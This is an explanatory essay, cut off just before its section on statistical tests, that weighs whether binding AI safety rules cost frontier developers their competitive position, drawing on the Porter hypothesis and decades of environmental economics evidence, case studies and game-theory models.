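# The Porter Hypothesis and AI Safety: Do Binding Rules Cost Developers Their Competitive Position?

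## The claim that safety rules lose races, and how to test it

The Porter hypothesis is the claim that strict but well-designed regulation can trigger innovation that offsets part, all or more than all of the cost of complying. Michael Porter, an economist and professor of business strategy at Harvard, made the claim about environmental rules in a 1991 article, and it contradicted what nearly every economist then believed. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) summarises the older view that a firm that has to cut its pollution has fewer options than before and so must earn less.

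The same disagreement now appears in debates about AI safety. Frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, face safety constraints, meaning duties or limits on how they train, test, release or use a model. Legislatures or the companies themselves impose these constraints to reduce harm. Many politicians and companies believe that developers who accept such constraints fall behind those who don't. If Porter was right, they won't necessarily fall behind. Economists have tested his hypothesis in other industries for more than three decades.

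### The race argument

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) also quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance credited America's open regulatory environment for the country's heavy investment in research and development. He cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as a warning, saying that smaller firms faced endless legal costs under it and that some had simply blocked European users. He also said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents. This complaint fits poorly with the others, because most frontier developers are incumbents, and a rule that shields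 them from newcomers does not make them lose their lead.

A month later the White House was collecting comments for a national AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's letter, Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and an American lead that was "not wide and is narrowing". Lehane objected specifically to US state laws, which officials can enforce more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year and asked for federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state law. Lehane described the harm conditionally, writing that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements that may hinder our economic competitiveness".

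Google's submission on the plan (2025), dated the same day as OpenAI's, describes a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Google complained that policymakers had often ignored the harm misguided regulation does to innovation and national competitiveness, and it too wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies would have had to follow the rules they opposed, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to look for other evidence.

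President Donald Trump repeated the argument to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but news outlets disagree about one word of it. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation" in the same sentence, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also treats the speech as a rejection of global rules. The wording affects whether Trump was objecting to strict rules of any kind, including American ones, or to global rules that might also cover China, which are the least likely to put American developers behind Chinese ones.

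The argument has already shaped policy. Under the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), federal agencies are to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related money, and to limit funding if the state's rules may make that funding less effective. A state that passes a strict AI law may therefore lose federal money in addition to what the law costs its firms. Researchers who compare strict states with lax ones will have to measure the two losses separately.

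*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article written against the claim that safety rules lose races, names three premises that must be true for the claim to hold. A burst of speed must produce a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase, safety rules must slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first must bring more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri doubts all of them. On whether leads last, the article cites the Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on that site shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Short leads make a head start worth less to a country, but they also mean that a developer whom a rule delays by a few months could drop from first place to third.

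Economists have most to offer on the premise that removing rules yields a real gain in speed, which Abiri calls the "low drag" assumption. Abiri's counterclaim that "environmental standards did not kill the auto industry; they created Tesla and BYD" is as confident as the politicians' claims, and it needs testing as much as Vance's does.

### What there is to lose

Vance spoke of an industry and Lehane mostly of a country. "Losing" means something different for each and must be measured differently, so evidence about one does not settle the other.

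For a product, the natural measure is market share, the fraction of buyers or spending that goes to the constrained product rather than a rival's. A firm can lose share in one product and still prosper, so profit and total sales are better measures for a firm. For an industry, economists often use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, such as labour, machinery, energy and materials. If a plant must hire inspectors who make nothing for sale, its productivity drops, even if it raises its prices and keeps its profit. For a country, the usual measures are average productivity and trade performance, especially exports. These can also diverge, since a country whose currency weakens may export more without its factories becoming more efficient.

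A study's level of analysis therefore limits what anyone can conclude from it. *Environmental Regulation and Competitiveness* (Rubashkina, Galeotti and Verdolini, 2014), for instance, examines innovation and productivity across the manufacturing sectors of European countries between 1997 and 2009. Such data can show whether a regulated sector became more productive, but not whether a particular firm lost its customers.

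People who speak of an AI race are often thinking of another measure, which is how many months one country's best model is ahead of another's. Research on environmental rules has no close counterpart to this measure. A developer can trail in capability and earn more than the leader, or lead and lose money, so capability leads and commercial measures are poor substitutes for each other.

### One-sided and shared constraints

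A constraint can be one-sided, binding only some competitors in a market, or shared, binding all of them. Lehane's objection to state laws is that they are one-sided, and it would be much weaker against a rule that Chinese developers also had to obey.

Whether a rule applies only to domestic developers or also to their foreign rivals depends partly on what triggers it. A California rule for developers based in the state would not apply to foreign rivals, while a rule for every model sold there would, although some sellers may leave the market, as Vance said of firms that blocked European users. A rule can also be only partly one-sided, since rivals may face rules at home. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, as Abiri describes them, require security assessments and filings about algorithms, but Beijing dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft.

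Google has since moved towards a shared constraint. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight. Companies that have developed a frontier model would become members, and the regulator would verify their safety practices before they launched such models in the US. Google also wants other governments to accept the regulator's approval as their own. It still weighs safety against "speed to market in a global race", so it has changed the remedy in its 2025 submission but kept the premise.

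A binding rule also differs from a voluntary promise, chiefly in who can end it. A developer that has promised to hold back risky models can drop the promise once a rival releases one. It therefore never has to lose more than it is willing to, but its rivals get little assurance. A developer cannot drop a law. This makes compliance more expensive for a firm that faces the law alone, but if all its rivals face it too, each has some reason to trust that the others will not cut corners. OpenAI's 2025 proposal was for a federal partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", with protection from state liability rules for companies that joined. International agreements have also mostly stayed voluntary. Abiri attributes this to the race argument itself, because each power fears that binding limits would restrain it more than its rival.

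One-sided rules are the concern in the race argument, and they are also the easiest rules to study. When a rule binds some firms and spares similar ones, researchers can compare the two groups in what economists call a natural experiment. This comparison can exaggerate the regulated firms' losses, because the unregulated firms may gain the customers they lose. If a regulated firm loses ten customers to an unregulated rival, the gap between them grows by twenty, twice the actual loss. Shared rules are harder to study because they leave no unregulated group in the same market for comparison.

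### Three versions of the Porter hypothesis

Porter's answer to the race argument is that a rule pushes a firm to re-examine its product or process, which leads to an innovation that improves the firm's business performance. The saving or gain in product value, called an innovation offset, counts against the compliance cost, which is whatever the firm spends or forgoes to meet the rule. Any of these steps can fail. Lanoie and Ambec, in *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*, credit the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer with separating three versions of the hypothesis in 1997. In the weak version, regulation causes more innovation of the kind it targets, whether or not the firm profits. For example, a limit on sulphur emissions leads firms to patent better smokestack filters. In the narrow version, flexible rules that set a result cause more innovation than rules that prescribe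 a method, so a cap on emissions produces more new ideas than an order to install a particular filter. In the strong version, the innovation offset exceeds the compliance cost, so the regulated firm or country becomes more competitive. For example, a paint maker that has to give up a toxic solvent might find a water-based recipe that is cheaper to make and use it to undercut its rivals.

In the journal version of their review, Ambec and colleagues (2013) report conflicting evidence on the hypothesis and frequent misunderstanding of what it claims. A rise in patents does not show that a rule paid for itself. A law that required AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities could well lead to better tests, as the weak version predicts, and still leave the developers poorer. Only the strong version directly contradicts the race argument. But the race argument can fail even if the strong version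 is false, because offsets may cover most of the compliance cost and leave a remainder too small to decide who wins.

### Ten plants

Studies of firms and studies of countries can reach opposite results and both be correct. In a hypothetical industry, ten plants each make 100 units a year and sell them for $1 each. Eight plants are modern and each spend $60 a year on inputs. The other two are old and each spend $98. A new rule then adds $3 a year to every plant's costs, and nobody invents anything in response.

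Costs at each old plant rise to $101 against revenue of $100, so both plants close. The modern plants stay open, with costs of $63 each. Their productivity, measured as units made per dollar of inputs, falls from 1.67 to 1.59, or by almost 5%, and each plant's yearly profit falls from $40 to $37. But the industry's average productivity rises by about 7%, from 1.48 (1,000 units from $676 of inputs) to 1.59 (800 units from $504), even though no plant has become more productive and every owner is worse off.

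The outcome then depends largely on who serves the closed plants' customers. If the rule applies only to domestic plants, foreign plants may serve them, and the country imports 200 units it used to make. Economists call this shift of production or trade towards places with laxer rules the pollution haven effect. Suppose instead that foreign producers face the same rule, and that the eight surviving plants can each make 25 more units at the old cost of 60 cents a unit. Each now spends $78 to make 125 units and earns $47, more than it earned before the rule.

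| | Before the rule | After it, if imports fill the gap | After it, if survivors fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of a surviving plant | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Yearly profit of a surviving plant | $40 | $37 | $47 |
| Average productivity of the industry | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Output of the industry, in units | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the case with imports, three researchers could correctly report different results. One who follows the surviving plants will find that the rule lowered productivity, one who uses national statistics will find that it raised productivity, and one who studies trade will find that the country lost ground to foreign producers. The national gain does not support the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, because it came entirely from the closure of the two worst plants and not from innovation. To distinguish gains from closures from gains from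 innovation, a researcher needs data on individual plants, including the ones that shut.

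## Porter's claim, the economists' reply and the theories that followed, 1991 to 2013

### The older view as an inequality

Before 1991 an economist could defend the usual view of regulation with one line of algebra. Let S be the set of everything a firm could do, meaning every combination of machines, materials and products open to it, and let π(x) be the profit from a choice x. A rule forbids some of these choices and leaves a smaller set R, all of which lies inside S. The best profit from the smaller set cannot exceed the best profit from the larger one:

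max π(x) for x in R ≤ max π(x) for x in S

A firm could make its best permitted choice even without the rule. It can do equally well under the rule only if the rule still permits one of the choices that would be best without it.

Nobody disputes the algebra, but two assumptions must hold for it to prove that rules never raise profits. Firms must already be making their most profitable choice, and the rule must not change what each choice earns by altering how rivals behave or what buyers will pay. Suppose a plant earns $8 million a year from a dirty process and would earn $9 million from a cleaner one that nobody there has studied. If a ban on the dirty process leads the engineers to find the cleaner one, the plant gains $1 million a year. If the best alternative earns only $6 million, the ban costs the plant $2 million a year. Porter believed that undiscovered, more profitable processes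 were common.

### Pollution as waste

Porter wrote in "America's Green Strategy", a 1991 article in *Scientific American*, that strict environmental rules do not inevitably hinder a firm's advantage over its rivals and that "they often enhance it", a line that Ambec and colleagues quote. The Environmental Forum's *The Porter Hypothesis* (1999), an essay collection, opens with his claim that the countries with the most rigorous requirements "often lead in exports of affected products". According to Pacific Standard's *Rules That Improve the Business Environment?*, Porter first suspected this when he noticed that German and Japanese firms led in environmental technology under tight rules at home. That pattern is weak evidence, since countries with strong engineering industries may also be the ones that can best afford strict rules.

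Porter and Claas van der Linde, a management researcher at St. Gallen University in Switzerland, made the full argument four years later in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They described pollution as a sign of waste. A factory buys a material, fails to use all of it, and then pays again to store, handle and dispose of the rest. They compared this with defects in manufactured goods. Companies once inspected finished products and repaired the bad ones, until they learned it was cheaper to prevent the defects.

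Porter and van der Linde disputed the economists' joke that nobody will ever find a $10 bill on the ground because someone would already have picked it up. They argued that firms miss many profitable opportunities because their managers have limited attention, poor information and incentives that differ from the firm's. They cited Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining. They also cited a large chemical producer that believed it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497.

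If firms overlook savings, a rule may help them in several ways, and Porter and van der Linde listed six purposes that good regulation can serve:

- It signals to companies where they are probably wasting resources.
- It makes managers collect information. More than 20,000 American plants, for instance, had to report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals, and many then reduced them without an order to do so.
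- It makes the return on cleaner technology less uncertain.
- It puts pressure on organisations that would otherwise carry on as before.
- It stops a competitor from gaining ground by refusing to invest while others are still learning.
- It secures a cleaner environment where innovation does not cover the whole cost.

The last purpose is a concession, because it covers cases in which the firm loses money. The fifth is served only if the rule also binds the firm's rivals, since an unregulated rival could exploit the firm's constraint to gain an advantage.

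Porter and van der Linde distinguished innovation that only makes pollution cheaper to treat from innovation that also improves the business. Cheaper treatment lowers the compliance cost and, in their words, "changes nothing else". Only an improvement to the business can produce a net gain. They called such an improvement a product offset when customers get something better, safer or cheaper, and a process offset when the factory gets more output from its inputs, stops less often or uses less energy.

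They also argued that strict rules can cost firms less than lax ones. A firm can meet a mild limit by attaching a filter to the end of a pipe, but this costs money and the firm learns little from it. A severe limit may force the firm to redesign the process, and the offsets come from that redesign. Compliance costs rise with stringency, but the offsets may rise faster. This is possible, but the argument doesn't establish how often it happens or how strict a rule must be for the offsets to exceed the cost.

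### The cases

Most of the evidence in the 1995 article consists of case studies, which Porter and van der Linde considered the only available way to measure both the costs of a rule and its indirect benefits. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for violating its permits to discharge water from plating. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a closed loop that purified and reused the water. Its water use fell from 500,000 gallons a week to 500. The purified water was 40 times cleaner than the city's, so the plating improved and Robbins rejected fewer pieces. It also saved more than $115,000 a year on water, chemicals, disposal and laboratory fees.

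Robbins saved $280,000 by building the loop instead of the treatment plant, but without the rule it would have built neither. The annual saving of $115,000 is closer to a true offset, since most of it would have been worth having even without the rule, and it repays the cost of the loop in just under two years. On these figures, Robbins is an example of the strong version of the hypothesis.

A 3M plant that coated tablets is a weaker example. It spent $60,000 to replace a solvent with a water-based carrier, which spared it $180,000 of pollution-control equipment and saved $15,000 a year in solvent. Without the rule, the plant would not have needed the equipment, so the solvent savings alone would have taken four years to recover the $60,000. A manager who turned the project down before the rule existed was not necessarily careless.

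Raytheon, an electronics and defence company, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought complete elimination impossible, but they eventually adopted a reusable cleaning agent based on terpenes, which are compounds found in plants. Both product quality and operating costs improved. Porter and van der Linde wrote that Raytheon would never have made the change without the ban. But part of the ban came from the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, so many of Raytheon's foreign competitors had to give up CFCs too. The case therefore shows that a rule can lead to a better product, but not what happens to a firm whose competitors don't have to follow the same rule.

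The broadest evidence in the article came from INFORM, an environmental research organisation, which studied 29 chemical plants in California, Ohio and New Jersey. INFORM identified 181 activities that prevented waste, and only one of them had raised net costs. Product yield rose in 68 of the 70 activities for which INFORM could document a change. Of the 38 activities with data on payback, nearly two-thirds had recovered the initial investment in six months or less. Annual savings averaged $3.49 per dollar spent across the 27 activities for which INFORM could calculate them.

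These returns are remarkable, but INFORM studied projects that plants had chosen to carry out. Managers usually don't start projects they expect to lose money, so a list of completed projects will look profitable whether or not regulation is profitable overall. INFORM also counted only waste prevention, and the same plants may have spent far more on treatment equipment and permits. The plants most often cited the cost of waste disposal as their motive, followed by environmental regulation.

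Porter and van der Linde put two important qualifications in footnotes. In one they conceded that a list of cases, "however long", does not prove that companies can always innovate and is no substitute for careful testing across many industries. The other concerns a Ciba-Geigy dye plant in New Jersey, where new environmental standards had led the company to re-examine its wastewater. The resulting changes raised the plant's yield by 40% and saved $740,000 a year, but the plant later closed. Porter and van der Linde gave no reason for the closure and said that the example still illustrated how regulatory pressure leads to process innovation. This is a fair defence of the weak version of the hypothesis, but the closure makes the example poor evidence of competitiveness.

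### Forecast costs and actual costs

Opponents of a rule usually rely on a forecast of its cost. Porter and van der Linde argued that such forecasts are typically too high, partly because they often come from the industries that oppose the rule and partly because they assume no innovation. In the debate over the 1970 Clean Air Act, Lee Iacocca, then a vice president at Ford, warned that the law would halt American car production after 1 January 1975. Congress passed the law, and production continued after that date.

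In their other examples, compliance cost less than expected. The pulp and paper industry forecast that one set of rules would cost $16.40 a ton, and the actual cost was between $4.00 and $5.50. When Congress created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, analysts expected a permit to emit one ton to cost $300 to $600 in the programme's first phase, but the price was $170 to $250. Companies that distil coal tar expected to need costly blankets of gas over their storage tanks to keep benzene from escaping. One of them, Aristech Chemical, found a way to remove the benzene in the first processing step and saved $3.3 million.

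These examples could also have been selected for having the best results. Richard Morgenstern, an economist and former visiting scholar at Resources for the Future, reported a wider count in The Environmental Forum. He and his colleagues compared regulatory agencies' advance cost estimates for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with the costs that followed. The estimates were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Agencies therefore overestimated costs twice as often as they underestimated them, but did so for slightly less than half of the rules.

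Morgenstern also found that when agencies overestimated a rule's total cost, they had often overestimated how much pollution it would remove, not the cost of removing each unit. Firms spent less than expected because they removed less pollution, which is not a sign of innovation. For the few rules in the sample that used economic incentives, however, the agencies consistently overestimated the cost per unit. That fits the narrow version of the hypothesis, although the sample is small.

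Overestimates of compliance costs are a good reason to discount what an industry predicts about a rule it is fighting, but they do not show that the rule pays for itself. A pulp mill that expected to pay $16.40 a ton but paid $5 is still $5 a ton worse off than a foreign mill with no such rule, unless it has found savings elsewhere.

### The design principles

Porter never claimed that every strict rule helps the firms it binds, and he and van der Linde called that reading a caricature. They thought American environmental law mostly discouraged innovation, and they proposed three principles for doing better. Regulators should let industry choose its methods. Rules should encourage continuous improvement rather than lock in a particular technology. The regulatory process should leave as little uncertainty as possible at every stage.

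Regulators leave the method to industry when they set a result, such as a limit on emissions. American laws had often required the "best available technology" instead, which gave firms little reason to look for a better one. Porter and van der Linde allowed an exception for extremely hazardous pollution that requires immediate action, where ordering a specific technology may be the only workable solution. They also advised regulators to act as late in the chain of production as practical, because this leaves more businesses free to change what they do.

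A fixed limit gives a firm no reason to cut pollution below it. Porter and van der Linde wanted regulation to encourage continuous improvement, so they preferred pollution taxes and tradable permits. A firm that pays for every ton it emits pays less with each further ton it avoids, however clean it already is.

To reduce uncertainty, they suggested that regulators commit to a standard for perhaps five years, so that a company can plan a new process around it. They wanted industry to help set standards from the beginning. They also wanted fewer lawsuits, citing a report that companies or others challenged four out of five EPA decisions in court. They argued that by the time the courts have settled what a rule requires, it is often too late to redesign anything, and firms can only add treatment equipment.

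The principles can conflict. A regulator that promises not to change a standard for five years cannot tighten it when a better technology appears in the second year. Taxes and permits reduce this conflict because they reward improvement without changing the rule, but they work only where regulators can measure the harm and put a price on it.

### When early movers gain

A country that regulates first may give its firms a head start in selling cleaner products abroad. Porter and van der Linde cited German companies, which had to reduce their packaging before most foreign competitors did, and Cummins Engine, which developed low-emission diesel engines in response to American rules and then gained share in international markets. They also cited Kamyr and Sunds, two Scandinavian suppliers that sold new bleaching equipment to pulp mills around the world. The Scandinavian example shows that the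 gain may go to someone other than the firm that bears the cost, since the equipment suppliers gained while pulp producers had to change how they made pulp.

All of this works only if other countries adopt similar rules. The US Superfund law made American firms expert in cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites, but Porter and van der Linde acknowledged that this expertise has little export value if no other country has similar requirements. They advised setting national standards slightly ahead of the rest of the world, but not far ahead or very different in kind.

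They recognised that regulators may be no better than firms at predicting foreign law, but answered that regulators have more resources for the task and that American rules influence what other countries adopt. That answer is stronger for the United States than for a small country, whose rules few others copy. In either case, the early-mover argument depends on rivals eventually facing the same rule, so it does not apply to a firm whose rivals never will.

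### The economists' reply

Karen Palmer, who later helped to separate the three versions of the hypothesis, and David Simpson answered Porter's 1991 article in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, published in June 1993. They accepted that companies miss good investments, but argued that searching for improvements costs money, so a sensible firm stops when it expects further searching to cost more than it will gain. If a rule then forces the firm to search and it finds something valuable, that does not prove it was wrong to stop, just as one lottery win does not prove that everyone should have bought a ticket. Judging whether firms search too little requires counting the searches that found nothing as well as those that succeeded.

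Palmer and Simpson also doubted that officials could find opportunities that managers had missed. This objection is less serious, because Porter's mechanism does not require officials to find the opportunities themselves. The people who drafted the ban on CFCs, for example, did not have to know about terpenes, because the ban only had to make Raytheon's scientists look for an alternative.

Porter and van der Linde explained the missed savings partly by inexperience, saying that companies were in a transitional phase and still knew little about their own environmental impact. If so, the easy savings should run out as companies learn, but Porter and van der Linde predicted that examples of offsets would multiply as companies and regulators became more sophisticated.

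The best-known reply appeared in the same 1995 journal issue as their article. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, argued that offsets are special cases and "minuscule relative to control costs". The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports the figures behind this claim. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis put US spending on pollution abatement and control at $102 billion in 1992, and the estimated offsets came to less than $2 billion. Palmer and colleagues added that, with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the country, it would be hard not to find a few that had benefited.

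The $2 billion is probably too low. Firms can report only the savings they notice, and a company that doesn't know it has 497 waste streams probably doesn't know what it saved by closing one. Some benefits, such as a better product, may never appear in the environmental accounts. But these omissions would not easily close the gap between savings and spending. If firms had overlooked nine-tenths of their savings, the true offsets would have been just under $20 billion, or less than a fifth of the spending. American regulation as a whole would have paid for itself in 1992 only if the true offsets were more than fifty times the estimate. A later review by the Environmental Law Institute reported average efficiency gains of 18 cents for each dollar of cost, which is well above what Palmer and colleagues' figure implies but still leaves firms with a net cost of 82 cents.

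Palmer and colleagues also spoke to officials at Dow Chemical and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had used as examples. Every official said that environmental regulation was a significant net cost to the company, despite some savings. Managers of regulated companies have an obvious reason to say so, but their statements are consistent with the case studies. Dow redesigned one process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year, and it could easily have lost more than that on its other environmental obligations.

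Economists also objected that compliance takes resources away from other uses, which Shaw and Stroup, in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?*, summarise as "other opportunities forgone". Engineers who spend a year on wastewater cannot spend it on a new product, and a case study that compares the project's savings with its budget leaves this loss out. Porter and van der Linde had anticipated the objection. They answered that companies had paid so little attention to environmental innovation that its returns were probably still high, and that pollution control took only about 3% of capital spending outside a few heavily polluting industries. The small share limits how much other investment the rules can have displaced, but it is weaker evidence about scarce engineers, because their time does not appear in a capital budget.

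The economists' abstract models assume that firms already make their best choices, so they cannot test whether this is true. Porter and van der Linde complained, with some justice, that studies which assume away innovation are bound to find a cost. But their own position is also hard to test, because they described existing American laws as badly designed and could attribute any unfavourable result to the design. The economist Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné pointed out in The Environmental Forum that supporters of the hypothesis could always say that researchers had studied only the wrong kind of regulation. The hypothesis becomes testable once someone specifies in advance which rules count as well designed.

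Palmer and Simpson had raised a more practical question in 1993. If strict rules help the firms they bind, why do those firms so seldom ask for them? Shaw and Stroup describe some firms that did. The timber company Weyerhaeuser supported logging restrictions that protected the northern spotted owl. The restrictions applied mostly to public forests, so they fell on Weyerhaeuser's competitors. Weyerhaeuser itself cut trees mainly on its own land and benefited when timber prices rose.

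Both sides can be right about the facts they cite. Ambec and colleagues credit the economist David Popp with observing that a few research projects earn enormous sums while most earn little. Suppose a rule makes 100 firms spend $1 million each on research. Five discover something worth $8 million each, and 95 discover nothing. The five winners gain $7 million each and would make excellent case studies, but the group has spent $100 million on discoveries worth $40 million. Morgenstern made a similar complaint, comparing selective case studies to "looking at the winners in a race".

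### Gains a firm could make alone

Other economists asked under what conditions Porter would be right. Their models fall into two groups, depending on whether the firm gains even when its rivals can ignore the rule. This distinction is the one that matters for the race argument.

One way a firm can gain alone from regulation involves a manager who keeps postponing profitable investments. *Can Environmental Regulations be Good for Business?* (Ambec and Barla, 2006) describes a manager who can spend c today to receive a benefit V in the next period. The manager discounts each period of delay by a factor δ, slightly below 1, so the investment is worth making if c < δV. People who procrastinate apply an extra discount β, also below 1, when choosing between now and later, so such a manager invests now only if c < βδV. If the cost lies between βδV and δV, the manager plans to invest next period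 but postpones again when that period arrives.

With V = 100, δ = 0.95 and β = 0.7, a project is worth doing if it costs less than 95, but the manager will carry it out only if it costs less than 66.5. The manager would therefore never carry out a project that costs 80, even though it would gain the firm 15. A rule requiring the investment would secure that gain, whatever the firm's competitors do. The same rule would also require a project that costs 110 and loses 15, so the result for an industry depends on how many projects of each sort it has. Ambec and Barla add that managers who know their own weakness may find a way to bind themselves without the government. For example, a firm can seek certification under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that commits it to continuous improvement.

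Caution can have a similar effect to delay. In a 1994 model by the economist Peter Kennedy, which Ambec and Barla describe, a manager who dislikes risk spends too little on research because they give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. A rule can correct this, but only if it increases the reward for successful research more than the reward for unsuccessful research. Ambec and Barla found it hard to say how often that condition holds.

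A firm's managers may also know more than its owners, who want the highest profit. *A Theoretical Foundation to the Porter Hypothesis* (Ambec and Barla, 2002) showed how a rule can then increase profit by reducing agency costs, the losses that arise when one person acts on behalf of another. In the paper's model, only the manager knows whether a research project has produced a cleaner and more productive technology, so the owners have to pay a bonus to make the manager report a success truthfully. They could pay a smaller bonus if they could credibly threaten to cut production after a reported failure, because the manager's pay depends on output. But the manager knows they wouldn't carry out the threat, because cutting production after a failure would hurt the owners too.

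A tax or limit on emissions makes the threat credible, because the old, dirty technology must then run at a lower level whatever the owners prefer. The manager has less to gain from reporting a failure, so the owners can offer a smaller bonus and find it worthwhile to invest more in research. If the rule costs the firm 3 and lets the owners cut the bonus from 10 to 5, they come out 2 ahead. The manager loses 5, so part of the owners' gain is a transfer within the firm rather than new wealth.

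These models show that Porter's claim is logically possible, but each does so only for a special case. Ambec and Barla concluded that a profit-maximising firm can gain from a rule only if some distortion exists besides pollution and the rule happens to reduce that too. They also noted that a flexible rule, which the design principles favour, may be a poor remedy when the problem is a manager who will not act, because it leaves more to the manager.

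### Gains that depend on rivals and buyers

Other theories assume that firms already make their best choice, but that a rule changes how profitable each choice is. For example, competitors often copy part of a better process that one firm develops, so each firm would rather wait for another to pay for the research. In a model by the economist Robert Mohr, which Ambec and colleagues summarise, a new technology becomes more productive as the industry gains experience with it, so no firm wants to go first and bear the cost of learning. A rule that makes all firms adopt the technology together can leave them all better off.

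A rule on a single firm has nearly the opposite effect, because that firm pays for the learning and its competitors copy the results. Palmer and Simpson similarly concluded that a national rule that overcomes this problem gives domestic firms an advantage only if the knowledge does not spread abroad, which they thought very unlikely among multinational companies.

A similar trap arises when buyers cannot tell a clean product from a dirty one. They will not pay more for the clean one, so under fierce competition only the dirty one survives. The most direct solution is a label that buyers trust. Porter and van der Linde praised Germany's Blue Angel, a government label for products that meet strict environmental criteria. They reported that after its introduction several harmful emissions from oil and gas heating appliances fell by more than 30%. A label can help a single firm that chooses to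 meet a high standard by letting buyers find it. Where no label exists and buyers judge the industry as a whole, one clean producer improves the reputation of all its competitors and receives only part of the benefit.

Regulation can also raise profits when firms have market power, sometimes without innovation. If a limit on pollution makes every firm in an industry produce less, prices rise, and the firms may gain more from higher prices than they lose in sales. Free permits for existing polluters add to this advantage, because newcomers have to buy the permits that incumbents received for free. Customers pay for these gains, and Ambec and colleagues note that the mechanism requires no innovation. Evidence that regulated incumbents became more profitable is therefore not enough to confirm the Porter hypothesis.

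Trade economists proposed a more elaborate mechanism. Suppose a domestic and a foreign firm dominate a market. If the foreign firm believes its rival is about to become much more efficient, it will cut its planned production and leave more of the market to the rival. But the domestic firm may be unable to convince the foreign firm that it will invest in new technology. David Simpson and Robert Bradford showed in 1996 that a strict environmental rule can make that commitment believable, because it forces the firm to invest.

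This is the only one of these theories in which a one-sided constraint helps the bound firm at its rival's expense, so it is the most direct answer to the race argument. It is also fragile. Palmer and Simpson had explained in 1993 that the result assumes firms choose how much to produce and accept the resulting price. It does not arise if they set prices and produce whatever buyers order. The savings from innovation must also exceed the short-run cost of the rule, and they may not. A government that wants its firms to do more research could subsidise it instead.

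### A game with two firms

An invented example shows how much it matters whether a rule applies to every firm. Two firms sell products that buyers cannot tell apart. Each firm now earns 6 and can invest in quality at a cost of 8. An investment by either firm improves the industry's reputation and so raises each firm's revenue by 5.

| | Firm B invests | Firm B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A invests | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 11 |
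| Firm A does not invest | A earns 11, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If both firms invest, each pays 8 and receives 10, so its profit rises from 6 to 8. But each firm gets back only 5 of the 8 it spends, so investing lowers its profit by 3 whatever the other firm does. Neither invests, and both profits stay at 6. A promise to invest together would not last long without enforcement, because either firm could gain 3 by breaking it.

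A shared rule that requires the investment raises each firm's profit to 8, and any penalty above 3 is enough to make investing the better choice. The rule leaves both firms with higher profits even though it removes an option from each. This is consistent with the inequality, which assumes that the profit from each choice stays the same. Here the rule changes the profit from investing, which is 3 when the rival is free to choose and 8 when the rival must invest too.

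If the rule applies only to Firm A, that firm has to invest and its profit falls from 6 to 3. Firm B could also invest and earn 8, but it earns 11 if it doesn't. The older view is correct for Firm A, because its options have shrunk and its rival's behaviour has not changed. A researcher who compared the two firms' profits would find a gap of 8, although Firm A has lost only 3. One who looked at the industry's total profit would see it rise from 12 to 14 and might report that the rule had been good for business.

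André, González and Porteiro (2009) published a version of this idea in *Strategic quality competition and the Porter Hypothesis*. In their game, two firms choose between an environmentally friendly product and a standard one, then compete on price. They show that both firms may choose the standard product even though both would earn more if they sold the friendly one.

The result depends on how the firms compete. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Vertical Differentiation in a Cournot Industry*, had the firms in the same game choose quantities instead of prices, and found that they may then adopt the green technology without any rule. The invented game changes in the same way if buyers can recognise the better product and reward the firm that makes it. If the investment still costs 8 but brings 9 to the firm that pays for it, each firm will invest regardless of what its rival does. A one-sided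 rule would then cost Firm A nothing, because Firm A would have invested anyway.

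## The first statistical tests, 1983 to 2011

Economists needed data on large numbers of firms, including those that gained nothing, to find out how often a rule pays for itself, which Porter's cases and his critics' models could not show. Some had begun collecting such data before Porter wrote his article, because American productivity growth had slowed in the 1970s and many people suspected that the new environmental laws were responsible. They mainly used regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other measured influences constant.

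### The standard equation

Most researchers measured the stringency of a rule by what firms spent on pollution control, which economists call abatement cost. A typical equation for productivity looks like this:

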